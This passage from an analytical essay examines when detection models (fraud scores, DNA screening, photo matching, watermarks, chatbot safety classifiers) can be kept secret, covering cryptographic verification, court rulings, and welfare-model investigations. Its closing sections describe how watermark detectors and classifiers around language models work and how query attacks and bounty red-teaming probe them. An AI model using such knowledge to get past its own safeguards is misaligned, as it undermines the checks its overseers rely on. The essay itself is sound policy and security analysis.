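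They also found a leak that had gone unnoticed through years of public argument. To save space, Apple encrypted each stored photo with a key calculated from the photo itself, so two people who stored the same file would produce the same encrypted file. Someone inside Apple who had a copy of an image could, in principle, encrypt it and see which accounts held it. The proofs were sound, but they covered only the matching protocol and not the storage system, which could have exposed people with only a few matches, whom the threshold was supposed to protect.

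### DNA orders and a hidden list of hazards

Companies that synthesise DNA want to refuse orders for parts of dangerous viruses. The list of sequences to look for is sensitive, because an attacker could use it to learn what to make or which variants would escape notice. Customers' orders are confidential too. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that screens orders of 30 or more base pairs without revealing either side's data to the other.

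The manufacturer's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. It converts each piece x into a number H(x) and disguises that number by raising it to a random power r. It sends the result to several key servers, each of which holds a share of a secret key k. Their combined replies give H(x)^(rk). The computer removes r to get H(x)^k, a code it couldn't have calculated alone. It sends this code to a database of hazard codes calculated with the same key. The database reports any matches without receiving the order itself.

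Unlike Winston, the manufacturer has to learn the result, since it must decide whether to fill the order. Each order is therefore a query, and the number of orders is limited because anyone who could make enough queries could uncover the list. Sherman and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* that the servers didn't reliably verify the identity of whatever connected to them, so an attacker who controlled one server might have got around the limits. They didn't break the cryptography, and a later version of the software fixed the problem.

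SecureDNA has an advantage over the phone designs because the manufacturer, who usually has no wish to evade the check, is the one who runs it. The suspect is the customer, who needs the manufacturer's machines and can't fake the answer as Winston can. This advantage depends on the manufacturer being honest, and it disappears when laboratories have machines to make DNA themselves, because the suspect then runs the check.

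### Trusted hardware and a comparison

Model owners can avoid this mathematics by running a small detector in an enclave, the protected part of a processor, and programming it to encrypt the verdict for them. An enclave can also issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running, so data holders could at least check that they all have the same program.

But in October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors using a home-made device that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud company may be able to prevent, but data holders have physical access to their own computers.

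| Design | Hidden from the data holder | What the data holder learns | What the model owner learns | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted word weights | Weights, threshold, scores | Number of features, probably the words too | Every message's score | 23 MB download with Paillier; a dishonest phone can fake scores |
| Encrypted intrusion rules | Rules and alarms | What kind of data the rules use | Result for each record | 27 seconds for 4,000 records |
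| Decision tree on two servers | The tree | The classification | Nothing, once offline | Open to query attacks; the servers mustn't pool their data |
| Apple's photo matching | List and matches | Size of the list | Details of matches above the threshold | Finds only known images |
| SecureDNA | Hazard list | Whether the order matches | Nothing about harmless sequences | Depends on limiting queries |
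| Enclave | Model, and verdicts if the program encrypts them | Which program is running | Whatever the program sends | Trust in the chip and its maker |

### Fixing a model in advance

None of these designs lets people who are judged by a hidden model check that the correct model was used. Kroll and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Before making any decisions, an agency would publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which keeps the rule secret but prevents the agency from later swapping it for another.

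A simple commitment is the hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the model does. For the word filter, the owner could hash "20, 15, −10, 30" together with a long random number and publish the result. Without the random number, if all four numbers were whole numbers between −100 and 100, an ordinary computer could hash all of the roughly 1.6 billion possibilities and find the one that matches. If a court later asks to see the rule, the owner reveals the rule and the random number, and anyone can check that together they produce the published hash.

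Often the owner will never want to open the envelope, and it can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank could prove to the house buyer, whose message about an urgent wire never arrived, that the committed filter scored it above the committed threshold. She would know that the bank had applied the same rule to her as to everyone else and hadn't made up a reason afterwards, but she wouldn't know what was wrong with her message.

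The same tools could restrain the agency if a court-appointed expert examined the model and approved its commitment. The agency could then prove that the encrypted weights on Winston's phone were the approved ones, and he would know that they weren't 1, 10 and 100. He would have to trust the expert instead of the agency's good intentions. Winston's phone could also prove that it had calculated the score correctly from some message, but not that this was the message he actually sent.

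Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed proofs for hidden lists of images like Apple's. Outside organisations, such as child protection groups in different countries, can certify that they approve everything on the list. The service can also prove that a particular lawful image, such as a famous protest photograph, is not on it. Users whose photos matched by mistake eventually find out, but not immediately, because immediate notice would give evaders a way to test images.

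Proofs that an image is not on the list need similar care. If anyone could demand a proof for any image, refusals would reveal which images are on the list. The service therefore has to decide which images it will give proofs for, and people who fear that it is looking for something else will want to know about the rest.

Proofs about whole models used to be too slow to be practical. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output, taking less than 15 minutes per run. A spam filter is much smaller, so computing time is no longer a good reason for an owner who decides a few thousand cases a year to refuse to provide proofs. It is still a good reason for a mail provider handling billions of messages, though such a provider could limit proofs to people who complain.

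Fairness is harder to prove because someone must first define it. *FairProof* (2024), by Yadav and colleagues, gives each person a certificate that anyone sufficiently similar would have got the same decision, even if they differed in a characteristic such as sex or race. A bank could use this to answer a customer who suspects discrimination. But the certificate includes how similar the other person has to be, which hints at how far the customer is from the decision boundary, and that would be useful to someone trying to evade the model.

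An owner could instead prove that the model flags different groups equally often in a particular set of records. But the owner might choose records that make the model look fair, or change them before committing to them. The proof would be convincing only if an outsider chose the records or if it covered the decisions the owner actually made. Even then, a test of equal error rates would assume that the labels in the records were correct. If police had searched one neighbourhood more than others, the records would show more offenders there, and a model could pass the test while repeating that bias.

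A proof can establish that a stated calculation, applied to stated data, gave a stated result. For the word filter, a proof could show that "urgent" added 1.5 points to everybody's total. Someone would still have to check real cases to find out whether people who write "urgent" are more likely to be fraudsters.

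## What governments may withhold, and what outsiders found in withheld models

Governments use detection models to choose whose taxes to audit and whose benefits to investigate. Many countries give people a legal right to see government records, so an agency needs legal grounds to withhold such a model. The usual reason is that offenders would use the model to escape detection. Countries differ in how much proof of this they require and in whether the agency itself judges that proof.

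### A secret formula for tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, scores tax returns to help decide which ones to audit. It developed the scoring formula, known as DIF, from surveys of how well taxpayers obeyed the law. DIF is named after the discriminant function, a statistical method explained in textbooks, but the IRS keeps the model's weights secret.

Susan and Philip Long asked for computer tapes of the survey data under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that FOIA covered the tapes, as long as releasing them didn't create a significant risk of identifying taxpayers. Congress changed the tax code two years later, while the Longs' cases were still running. In *Long v. IRS* (1984), the Ninth Circuit found that Congress was clearly targeting those cases.

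Under the amendment, no law requires the IRS to disclose "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns for examination" or the data behind them. This exemption applies only if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair" tax enforcement. The provision was still in the U.S. Code in February 2026.

The IRS feared that someone could work out the DIF formula from the data tapes, which gave Congress a technical reason to protect the data as well as the formula. Anyone with the word filter's training messages could refit its weights in much the same way.

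The amendment left open who decides whether disclosure would do serious harm. A lower court had checked only that the head of the IRS had found such harm, not whether he was right. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a judge must decide the question afresh and that the IRS bears the burden of proof. The judge should give weight to the agency's expertise but needs detailed evidence, which the IRS can present in private to protect the formula. The IRS had not explained why releasing these particular tapes would endanger the formula.

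This is a demanding test, but hearing the evidence in private weakens it. If the judge hears only from the IRS, no opposing expert can point out that weights fitted to old tapes may differ from the current weights.

Congress can also send in its own auditors, who can report problems without publishing a model's weights. *IRS Return Selection*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed chose returns to audit. It found that some procedures met the required standards, but that objectives were unclear and staff documented and monitored their decisions inconsistently.

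### Law enforcement records in the United States

Other US agencies can rely on FOIA's exemption 7(E). According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, it protects "techniques and procedures" for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions. It also protects guidelines for those investigations or prosecutions if disclosing them "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

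Exemption 7(E) is much easier to satisfy than the tax code's test, which requires the IRS to show that disclosure will seriously impair enforcement. An agency using 7(E) has to show only that disclosure might reasonably lead to a risk.

Some agencies may not have to show that publication would help an evader. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 7(E)* explains that courts disagree about whether this condition applies to techniques and procedures or only to guidelines. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applies it to both, and Canavan (2021), in *Whose Line Is It Anyway*, argues that other courts should too. If a court calls a detection model a technique and doesn't apply the condition to techniques, the evidence about substitutes and queries would be irrelevant.

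Courts have applied the exemption to details that resemble a model's features. In a case that reached the Eighth Circuit (2024), a lower court had let the IRS black out passages about signs of a heightened risk of fraud or identity theft. In a 2012 case summarised by the Department of Justice, a judge let the government withhold the transaction and function codes of a border enforcement database. The judge didn't consider the codes to be techniques, but accepted that releasing them would reveal guidelines and could help people circumvent the law.

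FOIA also requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the protected material. An agency might therefore have to name its learning algorithm while withholding the features and weights. The requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the judge decides without deferring to the agency and the agency must prove that it may withhold the material.

### SyRI and a model the judges couldn't examine

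A Dutch court had to judge a detection system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), without seeing its model. SyRI let the government combine records from tax, benefit and municipal offices to look for fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data. If SyRI flagged someone and an analyst agreed the case deserved investigation, the government filed a risk report, which could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing.

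The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records what the state disclosed about its model. The model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged only people whose total reached a cut-off. This scoring resembled the word filter's. The state kept the indicators, points and cut-off secret because citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour.

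It had given a few examples of suspicious patterns, such as a bank balance that grew exponentially in a year, or a welfare recipient with savings in an account that the tax office knew about but the welfare office didn't. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* argues that many of the factors were already known or predictable. If so, secrecy mainly protected the weights and the cut-off.

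The state also said that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system. The court couldn't check this, or whether the indicators were related to fraud. It also couldn't tell whether the model discriminated against poor people or immigrants. The court took that risk seriously because the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas.

The court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that a system like SyRI could be a suitable response. But it held that the law had to provide either insight into the model or compensating safeguards. The law didn't require an independent review before each project, which might have been such a safeguard.

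The court objected to a system that nobody outside the government could verify, but it refused to order the state to disclose the model and didn't decide whether publication would help fraudsters. The judgment is therefore narrower than the account by Human Rights Watch (2020), which reported that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked.

In 2018 a political party had drafted a motion asking the government to publish SyRI's algorithms or, if that was impossible, to allow a technical audit. The responsible minister advised against the motion, warning that offenders could adapt if they knew the risk models. This is a reason not to publish the models, but it hardly rules out a confidential audit. The state didn't appeal the ruling, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case.

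### Explaining a decision without handing over the formula

When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, European data protection law gives that person a right that doesn't depend on what the public may see. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet, which cited trade secrets when she asked how it had arrived at the score.

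An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that a woman should get the data used to calculate her credit score, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. For a credit score, disclosing all this would come close to publishing the trained model.

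The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that she had a right to know which of her data the company had used and how, in terms she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

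Telling people what would have changed a decision works less well for detecting offenders than for scoring credit. The explanation that people find most useful is often one that reveals an input the model would classify differently. Telling the house buyer that the word filter would have let her message through without "urgent" would help her, but it would help a fraudster equally.

The judges were considering trade secrets rather than evasion, so they didn't have to resolve this conflict. EU countries can pass laws that restrict the right of access to prevent or investigate crime, and police work falls under separate rules. The right also doesn't apply if a person makes the decision with only limited help from a model. The Dutch state argued that SyRI's risk reports weren't automated decisions covered by the right, and the court in The Hague didn't decide the question.

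The Austrian case also shows why someone must compare an explanation with the actual model. According to the Viennese court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman suggested she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had gone against her. A cryptographic proof could expose such a mismatch, but so could a court with access to the model.

### Europe's non-public register

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to register many high-risk systems in a mostly public database (European Commission, *Article 49*). Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and designated national authorities can open.

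Even these authorities learn little about a model from the register. The entry includes the model's name and purpose, but not the short description of its data and operating logic that providers of other high-risk systems have to publish. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the items that entries for police and border systems can omit. An agency using such a system also doesn't have to enter a summary of its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

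National regulators can demand further documents, including source code in some circumstances. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation through those regulators when they need it for their work. These powers do not give suspects or journalists access to the model.

The register's starting date is unclear. The law originally set it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main requirements for systems of this type to 2 December 2027, and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use. It didn't postpone the article that requires registration, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* quotes a report that registration appeared to have slipped to the second half of 2027.

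Systems that decide whether people can receive or keep welfare benefits belong in the public part of the register. It is less certain whether a model that only selects recipients for investigation belongs there too. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud model might not appear in either part.

### Britain's transparency standard

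The British government asks public bodies to describe their models in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Each record has a short summary for the public and a longer section on the tool's purpose, data, type of model, performance and risks. Departments don't have to publish weights or thresholds.

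The exemptions follow Britain's Freedom of Information Act. A department can omit details, or the whole record, if it would be entitled to refuse a request for the same information. One ground for refusal is that disclosure would be likely to harm the prevention or detection of crime, or the collection of tax. Under the Act, the department must also weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure.

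The department makes this judgment itself when it prepares a record. Someone who wants more information can file a freedom of information request, complain to the Information Commissioner about a refusal, and appeal to a tribunal. But people can't easily challenge a missing record if they don't know the model exists.

| Rule | What the model's owner must disclose | To whom | Who judges the claim of harm |
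|---|---|---|---|
| US tax code | Neither the selection standards nor their data, if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement | Nobody outside, except a judge in private | The IRS, then a judge |
| US exemption 7(E) | Whatever the agency can separate from protected material | Anyone who asks | The agency, then a judge |
| SyRI ruling | Enough to verify the system, unless other safeguards make up for secrecy | The ruling doesn't specify | A court |
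| EU right to an explanation | How the person's data led to the result, but not the formula | The person judged | A data protection authority or court |
| EU register, police and border systems | Name, purpose and status, but not data or logic | The Commission and national authorities | Lawmakers, in advance |
| British standard | Purpose, data, type of model and performance, but not weights | The public | The department; for requests, also the Information Commissioner and a tribunal |

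Most of these rules let an agency keep the weights secret if it gives a plausible reason. None requires evidence from an experiment like the one in Kenya. Judges have to rely on the agency's expertise or on general arguments about gaming, and legal scholars disagree about how strong those arguments are.

### When the fear of gaming is a good reason

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy policy in the Clinton White House, compared the effects of disclosure on attackers and defenders in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. After that, its value depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence in time.

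By these criteria, a spam filter is a poor candidate for secrecy. Spammers can send millions of messages, see which ones arrive and share the results. A welfare recipient may face one investigation in several years and never learn whether a model prompted it. Secrecy should therefore last longer for a welfare model, if the model contains anything recipients could exploit.

In *The Algorithm Game*, Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky (2018) define "gaming" as changing a model's estimate without changing the trait it is meant to measure. People may avoid the model, change their conduct, supply false information or hide the truth among irrelevant data. Owners respond with countermoves such as secrecy or frequent revisions. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that legal demands for transparency can give the people being scored an advantage over owners. They don't consider all gaming harmful, since a model may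 serve bad goals.

Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, accept that gaming happens but think owners exaggerate the threat. People can't game a feature they can't change, and if a feature is closely tied to what the owner cares about, changing it isn't gaming. Cofone and Strandburg also point out that owners have other reasons to want secrecy, such as avoiding criticism and competition, so courts and lawmakers shouldn't simply accept their claims about gaming.

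The disagreement is partly about who should have to prove what. Bambauer and Zarsky show that gaming can impose real costs, which lawmakers should consider before they require disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg show that these costs arise only under certain conditions, which an owner can reasonably be expected to demonstrate. Their conditions can serve as a test if an agency applies them to each feature it wants to hide:

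1. Could a person change the feature, or make the record show something false?
2. Would the offence remain after the change?
3. Would the change cost the person less than escaping detection is worth?
4. Would disclosure tell the person something that they couldn't easily guess?

The risk of gaming justifies hiding the feature only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The agency should then ask the fourth question again about the weight and the threshold, because people may be able to guess that a feature counts but not how much it counts.

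The test checks features one at a time, so it can miss several small changes that together would bring someone below the threshold, even if none would alone. It also can't measure the third answer, although studies like the Kenyan one could help. But it prevents an agency from using one fakeable feature as a reason to hide all the others.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. In *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), WIRED and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports explained how they had analyzed the model. They had asked many European authorities for such models, and most refused. Rotterdam first supplied code and documents, and handed over the trained model only when it faced a possible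 court case.

The model had 500 decision trees and used 315 features. The city had trained it on the records of 12,707 people it had investigated. The journalists ran the model on invented recipients and on the training data, changing some features while keeping others the same. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Some features were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance.

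A few of the features show how the four questions work:

| Feature | Could a recipient change it cheaply? | Would fraud remain? | Does gaming justify secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age or sex | No | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of Dutch | Not quickly | Yes | Hardly |
| Length of last relationship | Yes, by lying, if nobody checks | Yes | Perhaps |
| Caseworker's comment on appearance | To some extent | Yes | Perhaps |
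| Number of emails sent to the city | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the number of emails, but that feature has no obvious connection with fraud, and Rotterdam could have removed it instead of hiding it. Age, sex and language are much safer to disclose, and they are the features that people who suspected discrimination would most want to know about.

Publishing the list of features would have given fraudsters little help. A recipient can't tell from a list of 315 items whether more emails raise or lower the score, and in a model of many trees the effect may differ from person to person. Publishing the model file would have been riskier, because recipients with the right skills could have tried different answers, as the journalists did. The city could have published the features and given the file to independent researchers.

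Rotterdam had stopped using the model before the investigation appeared. The city's auditors had warned in 2021 that some of the data could bias the results, and the city couldn't rule this out. Internal scrutiny therefore did more than publicity to end the model's use, although the journalists gave outsiders a much clearer account of what had gone wrong.

Amsterdam later tried to build a better model in the open. The city limited the model to 15 features, consulted welfare recipients and commissioned outside checks. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city corrected this, but in a live trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and Amsterdam abandoned it in 2023. The journalists who reported this in 2025 had access to the model and its results. Although openness didn't make the model fair, it helped the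 city discover the problem before using the model on everyone.

### Benefit scores in Britain and France

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal fairness analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department hadn't tested for bias by race, sex or religion, among other characteristics.

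It replied that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, because a member of staff always made the final decision. This is only partly reassuring, because someone the model wrongly selects may wait longer for the money even if an official later approves the claim.

The released documents didn't show which age groups or nationalities the model selected more often. Withholding this may pass the test even though claimants can't change their age. A gang that claims advances under stolen identities can choose whose identities to use, and would benefit from knowing which ones attract less attention. The department therefore has a better argument than Rotterdam would have had for withholding which groups are selected more often. It could still publish the size of the disparities, which wouldn't help a gang choose whom to impersonate.

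France's family benefits fund (CNAF) gives recipients a monthly score between 0 and 1 and investigates cases with high scores. The system covers households with more than 32 million people. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of two versions used between 2010 and 2018 and published its analysis in November 2023. CNAF refused to release the version then in use because it said people could use it to get around the checks.

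The old versions were logistic regressions with around 40 features. La Quadrature du Net entered the details of typical households into them and compared the scores. Low income, unemployment and living in a disadvantaged area raised the score, as did receiving the disability allowance while working. Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports published their own investigation soon afterwards. CNAF defended the score as a way to find incorrect payments, not to target poor people.

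Both descriptions can be accurate. Mistakes are presumably more common when a benefit depends on an income that changes every month, and people with such incomes are often poor. Investigators who followed an accurate score would then still check mainly poor households. Few of those households could game these features without giving up money or moving house. They could misreport their income without doing either, but the fund can compare it with tax and employment records.

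### Racial disparities in US tax audits

American researchers learned more by working with the IRS's records under confidentiality rules. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and corrected for the uncertainty. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

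Most of the difference came from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants, although the selection system didn't use race. The researchers couldn't explain this gap by differences in income or family size alone.

They then simulated other ways of selecting returns, using results from the random audits that had replaced the surveys the Longs had asked for. Selecting the claimants who probably owed the most unpaid tax would have led to fewer audits of Black claimants, while concentrating on wrongly claimed credits would have led to more. The disparity seemed to come more from what the IRS was trying to find than from any particular weight.

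The IRS could disclose a choice to look for wrongly claimed credits without publishing its formula. The disclosure would give tax cheats little help, but it would let the public debate whether the agency should look for larger sums elsewhere.

In May 2023, IRS head Daniel Werfel told senators that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. He promised to review how the agency selected claimants of the credit for audit, and the agency later announced that it would substantially reduce these audits. This did not require any outsider to see DIF's weights.

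### Whether disclosure led to evasion

Neither the investigations nor the agencies' replies describe anyone who used these disclosures to avoid detection. This doesn't mean that publishing a model is safe, because a cheat could have learned very little from any of them about a model still in use. Rotterdam had stopped using its model, and the French code was years out of date. The British documents described unequal results but not how the model produced them, and the American researchers didn't publish the selection formulas.

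Colombia remains the better evidence of harm from disclosure, because officials there received a current formula with the points for every answer. The European and American disclosures were much more limited but still revealed serious problems. A list of features, a test for unequal error rates, or an old version of the code was often enough to reveal them, and in the American case, letting independent researchers see confidential records was enough.

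## How AI developers decide what to release about detectors and safety classifiers

Freedom of information laws rarely apply to private companies, so an AI developer can mostly decide what to publish about a detector. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, examined this choice for tools that recognise faked images, video and audio. Journalists and human rights groups want such tools, but the more people can use one, the more easily forgers can test their work against it. After consulting ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work, they concluded that no single policy suits every detector.

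### Who gets access, and to how much

Leibowicz and colleagues ask who needs the detector, how capable its opponents are, and how much of it each group has to see. They distinguish five levels of exposure, here in descending order:

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The model and its parameters, to run as often as they like |
| Open access queries | Almost unlimited verdicts, but not the model |
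| Public untrained model | A full description without the parameters |
| Controlled access service | Verdicts for approved users, often a limited number |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that the detector exists |

Under the policy of open algorithm, closed model, an owner releases a "public untrained model", publishing the whole method but answering no queries. Leibowicz and colleagues judge that this gives away less than open queries, where the owner hides the parameters but answers everybody's queries. The query attacks of Lowd and Meek and of Tramèr and colleagues support that ranking.

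An evader needs training data, computing power and engineers to use a published method. An intelligence agency has all three. A school bully doesn't, but may be able to use a tool that someone else has built. In one hypothetical example from Leibowicz and colleagues, a researcher publishes a generator that defeats the public detectors, and a student wants to add its code to free video software, which would let bullies use it. Withholding the best trained models is meant to prevent this, but Leibowicz and colleagues don't expect it to stop an intelligence agency.

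How much outsiders can learn about a detector also depends on how its owner uses the verdicts. A video's maker learns the most if a platform removes the video immediately, and nothing if the platform uses the verdict only in overall statistics. Leibowicz and colleagues would therefore use the strongest detectors sparingly, for example on material that could affect millions of lives.

Leibowicz and colleagues propose that a few trusted organisations share the strongest detection models. Journalists would get weaker versions through non-profit hubs, with a limit on queries, and a hub that vetted its users carelessly could lose access. If a video looked especially harmful, the hub could have it checked with a stronger detector. They call the aim "goldilocks exposure", meaning neither too much sharing nor too little. With too little, fewer researchers would work on detection and most newsrooms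 would have outdated tools.

Secrecy can't make up for a weak detector, though. In a 2020 contest funded by Facebook, one entry correctly classified about 83 percent of the videos made for the contest but only 57 percent of videos from real users. The best entry on the users' videos scored about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Watermarks

Leibowicz and colleagues also wanted developers of generators to mark the output, since a deliberate mark is much easier to find than an accidental flaw. Google's SynthID, announced in August 2023, adds invisible marks of this kind.

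Google has published the code for SynthID Text, which watermarks text generated by language models. Google's guide for developers, *SynthID*, tells them to keep their watermarking settings private, including the key, a list of random integers. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words. SynthID Text uses the key and the preceding few words to give each candidate a random-looking score, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose high-scoring words. Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and check whether they are higher than chance would explain.

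Suppose, to simplify, that each word in unmarked text scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The scores for 1,000 words will then add up to about 500, give or take 16. If the watermark raises the probability of a 1 to 56 percent, the total will be about 560, which fewer than 1 in 10,000 unmarked texts of that length would reach.

Keeping a text watermark's key secret is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than hiding a fraud model is, because the key is random and outsiders can't approximate it by training on their own text. But a watermark key is harder to retire than a cipher key, because the owner still needs the old key to recognise text it has already marked, even after switching to a new one for future text.

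*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with images: Google can update its detector at any time, but it can't change the watermarks on images already in circulation. One neural network adds the watermark and another finds it. Google has described its goals, the threats it considered and its tests in detail, but it keeps the networks proprietary. Gowal and colleagues explain that internal use exposes the least to attackers, and that publishing one model could make related private ones easier to attack.

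The tests used SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of unmarked images, it recognised 99.98 percent of marked images after ordinary edits such as cropping and compression. Outsiders can repeat the tests on several of the rival watermarks, which are free to download, but they would have to become partners to repeat the tests on SynthID-O.

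Access to the detector has changed more than access to the model. In May 2025 Google opened it to early testers, with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers (Google, *SynthID Detector*). A year later, the public had already used a similar check in the Gemini app 50 million times, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 Google began letting anyone query the detector through its website. The detector also recognises marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Apple is due to follow.

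OpenAI opened its checking tool to the public in May 2026 and let other companies' software use it from July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark, because an image can lose the evidence of its origin. Anthropic has been more cautious, offering its watermark detector to a limited group that includes selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to meet their legal obligations. Others can apply through a form, and Anthropic plans to widen access.

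European rules also encourage access to detectors. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* helps companies meet the AI Act's requirements for marking such content. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories must offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. They can run the detector on servers in the EU or let others install it, so they don't have to publish the model. Detectors for unmarked content are optional, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, because the code treats them as too immature.

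I think developers are making watermark detectors more available mainly because a watermark is of little use to a reader who can't check it. A bank has no comparable reason to let customers run its fraud model, because they don't need to.

Even when anyone can query a detector, they still can't check the detector itself. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that only the holder of the key can test for a text watermark, and that nobody can independently confirm the result. A writer whose employer accuses her of using a chatbot can't have another laboratory repeat the test. In principle, the provider could use the cryptographic methods described earlier to commit to its key in advance and prove that it had applied the test correctly.

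### Classifiers around language models

Developers also put classifiers around chatbots to catch dangerous requests and answers. These classifiers are detection models in the strict sense, and developers can hardly hide the results, because users notice when a chatbot refuses.

Anthropic published its method for training safety classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. A language model uses the rules to write examples, and the classifiers learn from those. Anthropic hasn't released the trained classifiers. It doesn't release the parameters of its Claude models either, so this may be ordinary company policy rather than a judgment about evasion.

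The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations with Claude, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Outsiders can't repeat the refusal measurement because the conversations are private, but they can send Claude their own requests and see what it refuses. Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack a prototype for bounties, and in February 2025 it opened a public demonstration for about a week. Such tests are particularly useful for a classifier that the public can query, since hiding its parameters doesn't prevent attacks made through queries.

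*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that saves money by using the expensive classifier only on content that a cheaper check has flagged. This version also includes probes, small classifiers that read the language model's internal activity. Publishing those probes would do little for other developers, because they were trained on Claude's internal activity and need Claude to produce it.

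In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a trained classifier in two sizes that anyone can download, use and modify under a permissive licence. OpenAI said it wanted feedback from researchers and people who work on online safety. It recommended the model for new or subtle kinds of harm, and for developers who don't have enough examples to train their own classifier.

Most classifiers learn what to flag from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, each website writes its own policy, and the model reads the policy and a post, then reasons about whether the post violates it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this as letting the model's users bring their own definitions and thresholds. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the model's parameters are public and a site can keep its policy private. But a policy is a much weaker secret than a random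 key, because many sites forbid similar things and tell their users so.

OpenAI hasn't published everything it uses. TechInformed reports that the public model builds on an internal one called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI has also described part of the structure of its biology safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes a passage explaining that a fast classifier first checks whether content is about biology.

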